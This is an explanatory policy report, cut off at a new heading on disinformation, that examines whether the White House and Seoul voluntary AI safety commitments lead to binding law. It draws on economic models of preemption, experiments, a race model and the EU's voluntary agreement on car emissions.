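# Do voluntary AI safety commitments lead to binding law?

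## What companies promised, and the claim that promises lead to law

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a company's public promise about how it will test, protect and release its AI systems. Breaking the promise carries no legal penalty of its own. Since 2023 the largest AI developers have made several of these promises jointly, first at the White House under President Biden and then at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Many of the officials and researchers who arranged or welcomed the promises expected them to become law. Others hoped they would make new law unnecessary. As of late 2026, there are enough statutes, failed bills and withdrawn rules to start checking who was right.

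### The eight White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 Biden announced the first set, with the leaders of seven companies beside him. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

1. Red-team their models, which means attacking them on purpose to find out what harm they can do, with both staff and outside experts. The risks to look for include help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, a model's capacity to copy itself, and bias.
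2. Share information with governments and with each other about dangerous capabilities and about attempts to get around safeguards.
3. Guard unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders. (The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Whoever steals them has the model.)
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Build watermarks or similar tools, so that people can tell when sound or pictures came from an AI system.
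6. Publish a report on every significant new model, covering its safety tests, its limits and the uses it does and doesn't suit.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Use their most advanced systems on large problems such as climate change and cancer.

These differ a good deal in how easily they could become law. A regulator can check whether a company published a report or runs a bounty programme. A statute that orders a company to help with cancer is hard to picture, so the last two items on the list are poor material for any test of whether promises become duties. Even the firmer ones are loose. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score anyone, because the original wording gave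 no criteria for deciding when a company had done enough. (The average score was 53%, on public evidence up to the end of 2024.)

Sixteen companies eventually signed. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were the first, in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September. Apple joined in July 2024, after launching its own AI product.

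Where the July 2023 commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The signatories gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so the commitments did not cover any model already on the market. Analysts at CNAS (2023), a national-security think tank in Washington, pointed out this limit three days after the announcement.

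Officials changed which models the promises covered for the September round. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applies them to any model stronger than the signing company's own best. Officials probably made this change because few of the eight new companies were about to overtake GPT-4, so under the July wording they would have promised almost nothing about their models. The revision also loosened some terms. Companies had to pay attention to the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and their red-teaming and information sharing had to fit with privacy law and existing contracts.

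### "Until regulations … come into force"

Both versions include an expiry clause. The companies intend the commitments "to remain in effect until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The preceding sentence describes the commitments as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". So the companies signed a text in which regulation is the expected next step.

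The clause doesn't bind any company to support a law or accept any particular rule. It describes only what companies intend. It doesn't specify a country or level of government, or who decides whether a new rule covers "substantially the same issues". A company could argue that a single state's statute released it from its promise on the matters in that statute, or that only a federal law would. If no such regulation comes into force, the promises have no end date. Wang and colleagues point out that the commitments stayed in place when President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

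The administration went much further than the companies in linking the commitments to law. In the introduction to the July text, officials called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Biden told the executives that managing the risk would take "some new laws, regulations, and oversight", according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, planned a bill and spoke of building on the pledges, according to KSL's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others agree to AI safeguards*. The White House called the September round of commitments "an important bridge to government action".

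The first step to follow the voluntary commitments was an executive order, a presidential directive to federal agencies, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Nine months later, the White House wrote in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) that the order had "built on the voluntary commitments". This is the administration's own account of its record, in a press document, and it doesn't identify any part of the order that came from the pledges. It does show that officials saw the pledges and the order as steps in one process.

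OpenAI, one of the signatories, described the commitments in similar terms. In the company's *Moving AI governance forward*, Anna Makanju, its vice president of global affairs, said they offered "specific and concrete practices" to policymakers considering new laws. James Steyer, who runs the non-profit Common Sense Media, was less hopeful. He said many technology companies have a history of not living up to voluntary pledges or to their professed support for strong regulation.

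Breaking a voluntary commitment can also carry legal risk. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, can act against a company that deceives consumers, and breaking a public promise can count as deception. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* applies this reasoning to the White House pledges, but explicitly cautions that they do not replace legislation. FTC lawyers look at the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer, so vague wording is only a partial defence, and they have brought hundreds of cases over privacy policies on this basis. But most of those cases ended in settlements, and a promise to guard model weights is not closely related to what consumers rely on when they choose a chatbot.

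### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a second set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen signatories, a far more international group than the one in Washington. Nine are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China.

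In the opening paragraphs of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, the companies reaffirm eight "best practices" that match the eight White House commitments almost item by item. The companies thus repeated the American pledges in a new pledge before any legislature had a chance to copy them.

The attention to severe risks and to frontier models was new. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, and the Seoul definition covers those that can "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". That threshold rises whenever someone releases a better model. A company whose models trail the leaders can also fairly argue that it has no frontier model and so has nothing to do under the commitments. Lawmakers have generally preferred a threshold based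 on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, used to train a model, typically 10^25 or 10^26.

The first of the three outcomes the signatories agreed to is that they identify, assess and manage risks. A company assesses its frontier models before it deploys them and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds, the levels of severe risk that it would consider intolerable without adequate safeguards. One threshold might be that a model gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The company explains how it chose its thresholds, describes the safeguards that will keep a model below them, and says in advance what it will do if a model reaches one.

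The process ends with a promise to halt. If a company cannot keep the risks below its thresholds, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is considerably more demanding than any other promise in either document, because it is the only one that commits a company to giving up a product. But the company sets the thresholds itself, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and judges whether the remaining risk falls below them. A company could therefore comply with the text and avoid ever having to halt by setting its thresholds high enough.

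The second outcome is accountability, which here is mostly internal. Companies promise to assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the first outcome, and to keep their internal governance under review. The third is transparency. Companies promise to tell the public how they are implementing these measures, except where disclosure would raise risks or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and to share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments. They also promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in checking their risk assessments and their adherence to their own rules. This wording does not require a third-party audit, in which an outside body checks whether a company follows its framework or whether its safeguards work, so a company that involves no outsiders can meet this commitment by saying so.

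Each signatory's main promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A safety framework is a document stating which severe risks a company tests for, what thresholds it sets and what it does when a model reaches one. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that companies began publishing such documents in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. Governments therefore took up something that a few companies were already doing and asked the rest to follow, which complicates the simple account in which companies change their behaviour after governments extract promises.

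Three days before the Paris summit, the British government added four companies to the list: the chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai (MLex, 2025). That brought the total to twenty, ten of which had also signed the White House commitments. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework.

The Seoul commitments have no counterpart to the "until regulations" clause. Signatories reserved the right to change their approaches as the science develops, provided that they announce the change and give reasons. Under those conditions, a company can weaken its framework and still comply.

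Outside experts nonetheless linked the Seoul promises to law, several of them in the British government's press release. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said that agreement on basic standards "helps lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto saw a step towards effective regulation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that other regulatory measures would "obviously" have to accompany the pledges, though this is more a claim about what should happen than a forecast. Press releases leave out hostile comments, so these quotes are evidence that the expectation existed, but weak evidence of how common it was. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the British technology ministry, when asked when it would push for mandatory commitments, replied evasively that the Seoul agreements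 "speak for themselves".

### The ratchet hypothesis

The ratchet hypothesis, named after a wheel that turns only one way, is the claim that voluntary commitments tend to become enforceable rules and are then hard to undo. Either part could be true without the other. The hypothesis also implies that the commitments help cause the rules. If a legislature would have passed the same law without any pledge, the pledge did not cause the law, even if the law came soon after it.

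Stated like that, the hypothesis is too coarse to test in one go. It can be split into stages:

1. Companies keep their promises, or enough of them do that lawmakers can see a working practice.
2. A legislature copies the practice into a statute. Shared wording is good evidence of copying, and so is a sponsor who cites the pledges. A law that simply comes later is weak evidence.
3. The duties spread to other jurisdictions and tighten, for example when a duty to publish a framework grows into a duty to let an auditor check it.
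4. Somebody enforces them. A regulator or court fines a company or orders it to act, or a credible threat of this changes what the company does.
5. The duties resist reversal. A law that nobody has tried to repeal, delay or override hasn't faced this test yet.

The second stage can succeed even if the first fails, since lawmakers might act precisely because companies broke their promises. Anyone who wants to count that as support for the hypothesis has to say so beforehand. Otherwise the hypothesis predicts nothing, because kept and broken promises would both confirm it.

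Each promise can have one of three outcomes in a given jurisdiction. It *held* if it became a legal duty. It *stalled* if it stayed voluntary. It was *reversed* if a company withdrew or weakened the promise, or a government did the same to a duty based on it. Each promise needs its own score because one law can produce different outcomes for different promises. For example, if a statute requires companies to publish a safety framework but leaves the decision to halt a model entirely to them, the promise to publish has held and the promise to halt has stalled.

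Some cases will still be hard to classify. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (November 2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic, one of the original seven signatories, had shared with members of Congress. By its account, the bill would make testing, published safety plans and incident reports compulsory for the largest developers. It would also override some state laws on the same subjects, which American lawyers call preemption. If Congress passed such a bill, promises would have held at the federal level, but the same vote might have reversed duties in some states. The bill is an early draft and one of several competing proposals, so for now it counts neither as promises holding nor as a reversal.

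The hypothesis would be weakened if governments kept renewing pledges without ever turning them into law. It would also be weakened if the laws they passed clearly had other origins, such as bills whose drafting began before the pledges or that cover matters on which companies promised nothing. Repeal, preemption, or years without enforcement would count against the later stages of the hypothesis. The most damaging finding would be that legislators dropped bills *because* companies had made promises, since the pledges would then have hindered legislation. Statistics can't settle the question because there are only a handful of jurisdictions, their governments watch each other, and the same few companies lobby in all of them.

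A pledge can also reasonably be seen as a success even if it never becomes law. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a new voluntary accord at the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They agreed to internal controls, internal teams to verify those controls, third-party auditors, and a committee of independent directors to review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. This report uses "stalled" only to describe a promise's legal status,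 since a promise that never becomes law may still be a success on this view.

Two months later, governments and companies issued another voluntary text, a France-led statement on sharing information about serious AI incidents. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the statement's content but said it would never work without regulators to follow up, "because it hasn't worked before".

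There are now binding rules too. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* gives the effective dates for the American states in the table below, and says that the bipartisan proposals in Congress have not yet become law.

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | Seven companies make the White House commitments | Pledge |
| September 2023 | Eight more companies join | Pledge |
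| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the executive order on AI; Trump rescinds it in January 2025 | Executive order |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments | Pledge |
| 26 July 2024 | Apple joins the White House commitments | Pledge |
| August 2024 | The EU AI Act enters into force; its duties for general-purpose models apply from August 2025 | Law |
| February 2025 | Four more companies join the Seoul commitments; deadline for safety frameworks at the Paris summit | Pledge |
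| January 2026 | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act takes effect | Law |
| January 2026 | South Korea's AI Basic Act takes effect | Law |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Pledge |
| November 2026 | Governments and companies endorse the France-led statement | Pledge |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect | Law |
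| 2028 | Annual independent audits begin in Illinois | Law |

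## Why a pledge might bring a law about or prevent one

The first joint pledges on AI safety came before any law on frontier models took effect. That order fits the ratchet hypothesis, that pledges lead to binding law. It fits the opposite claim equally well, because companies could have made the pledges to prevent laws and seen some pass anyway. People close to the AI companies argued for the ratchet hypothesis in 2023 and 2024. Economists developed the theory behind the opposite claim in the 1990s, with chemical plants in mind.

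### The case for the ratchet

The case developed around one kind of document, the responsible scaling policy (RSP), an early form of safety framework. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes an RSP as stating how capable a model a developer can handle safely and when the developer should stop until its protections improve. METR's staff, who had been consulting on the idea, expected voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI". They intended RSPs as a first step that worried companies could take on their own.

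Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was refining and campaigning for responsible scaling policies (RSPs), argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that voluntary RSPs are no substitute for regulation, because some developers would probably never adopt them and oversight would be inadequate. But he thought that companies which adopted RSPs made effective regulation more likely, and he would have had serious reservations about RSPs if he had believed they made it less likely. Christiano granted that a durable, global and enforced pause that also covered hardware would reduce the risk further, but he thought it would be costly and politically hard. He thought RSPs could get most of the benefit and win over people with a wider range of beliefs about AI.

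In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's responsible scaling policy (RSP), complained that advocates of a pause had no coherent policy to offer. He considered an RSP concrete because it lets a company scale up its models only if its tests show that this is appropriate. He called good RSPs "basically necessary as a first step". When a reader wished that RSP advocates would also ask for licensing or a moratorium, Hubinger replied that he had never thought RSPs were all that was needed.

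Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) describes commitments in which a developer promises that if a model has a certain capability, certain protections will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they aren't ready. For example, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure ordinary users couldn't get that help from it. Karnofsky saw these commitments as a way to try out a possible framework for regulation and build consensus around it. People who disagree about whether the danger is close can still agree on what a company should do if it arrives.

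By October 2024 Anthropic itself was asking for a law. *The case for targeted regulation* (Anthropic, 2024) relies heavily on the speed of AI progress. Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the real software problems in the SWE-bench test in October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% a year later. The company wanted a statute that would require every large developer to publish a policy like its own Responsible Scaling Policy and provide some way to check whether the developer's statements were true.

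Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later described the problem lawmakers faced in 2023 and 2024. Regulators often lack the information to weigh the trade-offs early on, but by the time a technology's effects are clear, it may be too late to manage them easily. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma. A voluntary trial is one way to get some of that information early.

Several of these people disclosed a stake in the answer. Hubinger worked for Anthropic. In *We're not ready* (2023), Karnofsky said that he was married to Anthropic's president and through her had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Their stake doesn't make their arguments wrong, but their expectation that laws would follow pledges is weak evidence, even if sincere, because we would expect people close to the companies to say this even if the companies were using pledges to hold off laws.

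### Four routes from a promise to a statute

These arguments contain four separate mechanisms, and any of them could work without the others.

The simplest way a pledge might lead to a law is by giving lawmakers a template. A legislator in 2023 who wanted to limit how much chatbots could help people make bioweapons had no tested procedure to put in a bill. After companies have tested their models for this risk for a year or two and published their frameworks, a drafter can require every company to do what some already do. The drawback is that companies wrote the template. A statute that copied the Seoul text would let each company set its own risk thresholds.

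Pledges also make a later law cheaper to obey. A company that has hired evaluators and written a framework has already spent most of what it would cost to comply with a law requiring the same things, so it has less to gain by fighting that law. It saves money only on the parts of a law that match its existing practice. Publishing a framework does little to reduce the cost of an annual outside audit, and a start-up that made no pledge would have to pay the full cost of both.

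A company that already does what a law would require may lobby for that law. Testing costs money and delays releases, so a rival that skips it can get to market sooner, and a law can take that advantage away. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, California's bill on frontier models, it argued that compulsory disclosure would level the playing field. It's hard to know how much weight to give such endorsements, because a company that expects some law anyway has good reason to back a mild one. Anthropic said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill.

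Finally, journalists, employees and legislators can check what a company does against its published promises, as Wang and colleagues did when they scored the White House signatories. Christiano expected published RSPs to give critics something definite to argue about. If a company breaks a promise, critics can use that to argue for a statute. But it is harder to accuse a company of breaking a promise that is vaguely worded or that the company has openly rewritten, as the Seoul signatories kept the right to do.

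A pledge that serves as a template or a public standard could lead to a law that every company opposes. Cheaper compliance and company support for a law can affect legislation only by changing how companies lobby, so evidence of them should appear in letters to committees and in lobbying disclosures.

### Promising just enough

Economists use "preemption" for the opposite effect, in which firms restrain themselves so that a legislature won't regulate them. (In law, the word means federal law overriding state law.) *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) gives a formal account of the economists' version.

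The model has three stages. First, firms in a polluting industry choose how much to clean up voluntarily, which may be nothing. Consumers then see the result and decide whether to enter politics. If they do, they pay a fixed cost to inform and organise themselves, then lobby for a stricter rule while the firms lobby against it. The rule depends on how much each side spends. Finally, the firms produce and sell their goods, and the total clean-up is the voluntary amount plus whatever the law adds.

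Politics is expensive for consumers, and firms can take advantage of that. They don't have to give consumers as much as the law would. They need only do enough that the law, *after* subtracting the cost of winning it, would leave consumers no better off. What firms do depends on how hard it is for consumers to organise:

- If organising is very costly, consumers would never campaign anyway, and firms do nothing.
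- If it is moderately costly, firms do just enough to keep consumers out of politics. The cheaper organising gets, the more they have to do.
- If it is cheap, keeping consumers out may cost firms more than a political fight. They may then do nothing voluntarily and take their chances with the legislature.

So in this model firms make their most generous promises when the threat of a law is serious but not overwhelming.

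Firms can also preempt a law more easily when they agree on their promises together, as Maxwell and colleagues show. A firm acting alone is tempted to leave cleaning up pollution to its rivals. The White House and Seoul commitments were joint, so they should have reduced the same kind of temptation among AI firms.

Once firms have voluntarily done some of the clean-up, each further step is worth less to consumers and costs firms more, so consumers have less reason to lobby for further law and firms have more reason to lobby against it. This contradicts the idea that a company that already complies will stop fighting.

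The public doesn't lose in this model. Consumers can still campaign after firms have cleaned up a little, and they would then get more total clean-up and spend less on lobbying than if firms had done nothing. So if they choose not to campaign, they must be better off than they would have been with a political fight and no voluntary action. The proof assumes that one side's lobbying has little effect on how much influence the other side gains from spending another dollar. Maxwell and colleagues warn governments against subsidising consumer groups too freely, since firms might then decide not to clean up voluntarily.

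Some of the model's assumptions fit AI badly. Voluntary clean-up is binding in the model, for example because a firm has built it into its plant, whereas an AI company can rewrite its safety framework. The model's firms are also identical, so none has a competitive reason to want a law that binds its rivals. This excludes company support for a law, which is one of the main routes to legislation in the case for the ratchet. Consumers in the model know what the clean-up is worth to them, but nobody can reliably quantify how much a published framework improves safety.

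Maxwell and colleagues offer evidence for only half of the theory. They found that American states with more conservation-group members per head had lower releases of seventeen toxic chemicals per dollar of industrial output. This suggests that firms do more when a law looks likely, but it doesn't show that the extra effort stopped any law.

Later models complicate the preemption theory. In *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion*, Lyon and Maxwell (2016) consider a firm whose voluntary clean-up reveals how green it is. The clean-up may head off legislation, but if a law comes anyway, regulators may demand more from that firm than from its dirtier rivals. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, add activists who can boycott a firm. With a regulator present, the firm restrains itself to avoid regulation, while the activists keep up their boycott to make regulation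 more likely. They find that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also causes delay.

The government's options also matter. Fleckinger and Glachant conclude in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement When Firms Self-Regulate* (2011) that self-regulation improves welfare if a regulator can only impose mandatory rules, but reduces it if the regulator opts for a voluntary agreement instead. The White House had roughly chosen a voluntary agreement in 2023, at least for the time being, so the older model's reassuring result may not apply here.

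### Do promises reduce the demand for laws?

All of these models assume that people calculate. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, used experiments to test how real people respond. They studied three groups that often press for environmental rules: voters, government officials and, with help from the conservation group Audubon, activists. Learning about firms' voluntary environmental programmes, even fairly modest ones, made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The result for officials counts most against the ratchet, because officials help to write the rules.

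Malhotra, writing for Stanford GSB (2019), explained that firms may be signalling to citizens, activists and politicians that they are trying to solve the problem themselves, so burdensome regulation is unnecessary.

The effect depended on how many companies took part. In their 2017 working paper, Malhotra and colleagues found it only when nearly all the companies in an industry joined. In the published article, they say more cautiously that it was strongest when all of them joined. It is debatable whether the AI pledges come close to that level of participation, since by the end of 2025 many more companies had signed the Seoul commitments than had published a safety framework. A voter who saw the list of signatories might be reassured, but an official who looked for the frameworks would have less reason to be.

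Two studies in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* found that news that companies had changed their practices could instead raise public support for a law, though the effect varied with people's politics. One possible reason is that a corporate announcement makes people see the issue as one that needs regulating.

The results may be compatible, because the researchers asked about different laws. Malhotra and colleagues looked at rules much stricter than the voluntary programme, while the studies with the opposite result covered laws that would require the same practice the companies had adopted. A pledge could therefore make a law that copies it more likely and a stricter law less likely. This explanation fits both sets of findings, but it is a guess. None of the experiments dealt with frontier AI, and what people tell a researcher is only indirect evidence of what a legislature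 will do.

### One inequality for both theories

An invented example shows how a pledge could prevent a law. Suppose that a law is worth 100 to its supporters and that winning it takes 40 worth of effort. They come out 60 ahead, so they campaign. Now suppose that companies make a pledge that delivers 70 of the 100 without any law. The law would add only 30, which doesn't justify 40 worth of effort, so the supporters give up.

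But the pledge may also make the law easier to pass, by giving drafters a template and turning some companies from opponents into supporters. If the effort needed falls to 20, the law's extra benefit of 30 is worth fighting for and the law passes.

More generally, supporters campaign when

*V* − *P* > *C*

where *V* is what the law is worth to them, *P* is how much of that the pledge already delivers, and *C* is the cost of winning the law. Both theories fit this inequality. In the preemption theory a pledge mainly raises *P*. In the ratchet hypothesis it mainly lowers *C*, and it might also raise *V* by persuading people that the problem needs a law. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and the answer could differ from one promise to another.

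In the example, the law came after the pledge, but the pledge didn't cause it. The supporters would have won the law without any pledge, and their net gain would have been 60 instead of 10.

A pledge can cause a law only if the law was not worth campaigning for beforehand. Suppose the law is worth 100 to its supporters, and winning it would originally have cost 120. A weak pledge then delivers 20 of the 100 and lowers the cost of winning to 60. The law would now add 80 for a cost of 60, so supporters campaign when they would not have done before. In general, if *V* stays the same, a pledge makes a campaign more attractive only when it lowers the cost of winning by more than the value it delivers.

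The pledges most likely to lead to laws are therefore those that do little good by themselves but make legislation much easier. A promise to publish a safety framework is a plausible example. Publishing a document doesn't make a model safe, but it gives people drafting a law something to copy. The Seoul promise to halt would do far more good if companies kept it, but a law would then add less.

Doubt about a pledge also matters, because *P* is the value supporters *expect* to get from it. If they think companies have an even chance of abandoning a pledge worth 70, they should count it as 35. The law then adds 65, and a campaign costing 40 is worthwhile again. So a company that wants to prevent a law needs people to believe its pledge will last. That may be difficult for AI companies, which have kept the right to revise their frameworks.

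The inequality simplifies a great deal. It treats supporters as a single person, assumes every campaign succeeds, and leaves out legislators who have their own reasons for acting, such as a scandal or an election.

### A model in which promises carry penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies a different question, which is whether voluntary commitments can work better than a general rule if somebody punishes those who break them. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well.

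In one model, two developers race towards a large prize. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money, or skips them and moves *s* times as fast. A developer that skips them has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out all its gains.

Two careless developers finish *s* times as fast as two careful ones but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − *p*. When the prize is much larger than anything earned along the way, carelessness is therefore better for the pair if *s*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, or equivalently if *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*. But carelessness also spreads at higher risks, because a careless developer beats a careful one to the whole prize. Careful behaviour wins out by itself only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*).

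Han and colleagues set *s* at 1.5 in most of their calculations, which puts the two thresholds at about 0.33 and 0.78. Between those thresholds, both developers would do better if both were careful, but imitation leads the population towards carelessness.

Penalizing every careless developer can help in the dilemma, but it can also discourage risk-taking below 0.33, where carelessness benefits both developers. Han and colleagues therefore let the two developers commit to safety before the race. The commitment counts only if both accept it. If one then cheats, either its partner or an outside institution slows it down, though a partner that does this also slows itself down. Developers who openly refuse to commit face no penalty.

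This arrangement did well at every level of risk. At low risk, developers who refused to commit and skipped precautions came to dominate. In the lower-risk part of the dilemma, the most successful developers made commitments, kept them and punished developers who broke theirs. They also skipped precautions whenever a rival refused to commit, so the rival gained nothing by refusing. At higher risk, most developers took precautions without any agreement. When punishment was less efficient, some developers survived by making commitments and ignoring them. Punishment by an institution gave similar results.

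The model provides little evidence about whether pledges become law, because it does not include a legislature. Its penalty exists from the start, whereas it is unclear whether anyone will ever create one for the White House and Seoul commitments. The developers in the model also race in pairs, so a commitment never has to hold across a whole industry.

A bigger problem is that the model leaves out harm to the public. In a disaster, the careless developer loses its winnings but bystanders are unaffected, so a policy with nearly a one-in-three chance of disaster can count as good for society. If the model included harm to the public, the range in which general safety rules do more damage than good would shrink, perhaps to almost nothing. The model still gives some support to voluntary promises with penalties attached. But Han and colleagues offer these as an alternative to general rules, so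 a government that followed their advice might have no reason to pass a wider law.

### What would tell the theories apart

A law that follows a pledge fits both theories, as the worked example showed. A company's support for a mild bill also fits both, since the company may want to bind its rivals or to avoid something stricter. Other observations would be more useful for telling the theories apart.

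One way to test whether pledges lead to laws or prevent them is to measure how much the laws overlap with the pledges. The overlap should be large if pledges tend to become law and small if they preempt it. However, some duties, such as publishing a report, are easy both to promise and to write into a statute, so the two could overlap even if the pledges had no influence on the law.

Lobbying records would show more, as long as researchers separate bills that copy a pledge from bills that go beyond it. On a bill that copies existing practice, the ratchet hypothesis implies more support from companies that kept their promises than from those that didn't. On a stricter bill, preemption theorists would expect signatories to cite their pledges as a reason for legislators to reject it. The best evidence would be direct testimony from legislators or governors on why they passed or dropped a duty.

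The share of companies that join a pledge can help test the theories because they disagree about its effect. If nearly every company joins, the ratchet hypothesis implies that a matching law should be easy to pass, since hardly any company would have to change what it does. The experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people lose interest in stricter rules at that point. If only some companies join, both theories leave room for a law, so a law passed despite a few holdouts does less to show which theory is right.

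If companies made promises mainly to head off legislation, they have less reason to keep them after a bill fails or a government hostile to regulation takes office. They would then be likely to weaken their safety frameworks and miss deadlines. Competition between developers could have the same effect. But if companies weakened their promises soon after a bill failed, with no new pressure from rivals, that would be hard to explain unless they had made the promises to prevent a law.

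## What became of voluntary agreements in other industries

Companies in other industries were making promises to governments long before anyone worried about frontier AI, and the outcomes of some of those promises are now known. European car makers provide the clearest example of a promise that led to binding law, which happened because they were missing their target.

### Cars: 140 grams by 2008

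In 1995 the average new car sold in the European Union emitted 186 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. EU governments wanted to bring that down to 120 by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. The European Parliament wanted legal limits and objected in principle to a deal with the industry. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, negotiated one anyway. In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA), whose members included BMW, Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, committed to an average of 140 g/km across its members' new cars by 2008.

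That meant a cut of about a quarter, which the European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998) puts at about 70% of the distance to 120 g/km. Some members would also sell models emitting 120 g/km or less by 2000, and ACEA estimated a range of 165 to 170 g/km for 2003 but didn't promise to reach it. The Commission wanted figures from national governments so that it could check progress without relying on the industry's own.

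Both sides wrote down what they expected to happen to the law. ACEA assumed that its commitment, if kept, would be a "complete and sufficient substitute for all new regulatory measures" on fuel consumption or CO2. Economists call this preemption. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 5 February 1999 on the reduction of CO2 emissions* (1999) states its intention to propose a law if ACEA missed the 2008 target or made too little progress towards it, judged mainly against the 2003 range. The only exception was if the companies satisfied the Commission that the causes were outside their control. Japanese and Korean manufacturers soon made the same promise for 2009.

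Cordes (2000) reported in the newspaper *European Voice* that the companies risked only their public image until there was a law. Legal experts also warned that the agreements might not survive a challenge at the European Court of Justice.

Emissions fell, but too slowly. The average had reached 158 g/km by 2007, according to the Zemo Partnership's *European regulations for new car CO2 emissions enter into force*. Without waiting for the deadline, the Commission reviewed the agreement in 2007, concluded that the voluntary approach had reduced emissions somewhat but had not met the target, and proposed a regulation. The EU adopted it in April 2009, with a binding average of 130 g/km that it phased in between 2012 and 2015.

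The 2008 average was 153.5 g/km, according to figures published by the European Parliament. This was 13.5 grams above the target, so the industry had delivered about 70% of the cut it promised. The figure covers all new cars, including Japanese and Korean ones, whose makers had until 2009 to meet the target. Correcting for a change in the test procedure would change it by only about a gram. The fall from 2007 to 2008 was the steepest since monitoring began. Transport & Environment's *How Clean are Europe's Cars* (2009), written by campaigners for cleaner transport, attributes the new fuel-saving models of 2008 to the approaching regulation, record oil prices and new car taxes based on CO2.

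The first stage of the ratchet hypothesis failed and the second succeeded. This is fair to count as support for the hypothesis, because the Commission had said nine years earlier what it would do if the companies fell short. It is much less clear that the pledge caused the law. The European Parliament was already asking for legal limits in 1997, so the agreement may simply have delayed a law that would have come anyway, which fits Egorov and Harstad's finding that self-regulation causes delay. The law was stricter than the pledge, but weaker and later than the 120 g/km that governments had originally wanted. The agreement probably did help by giving lawmakers a measure that the industry had already accepted and a decade of data on it.

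### Disinformation: a code attached to a law

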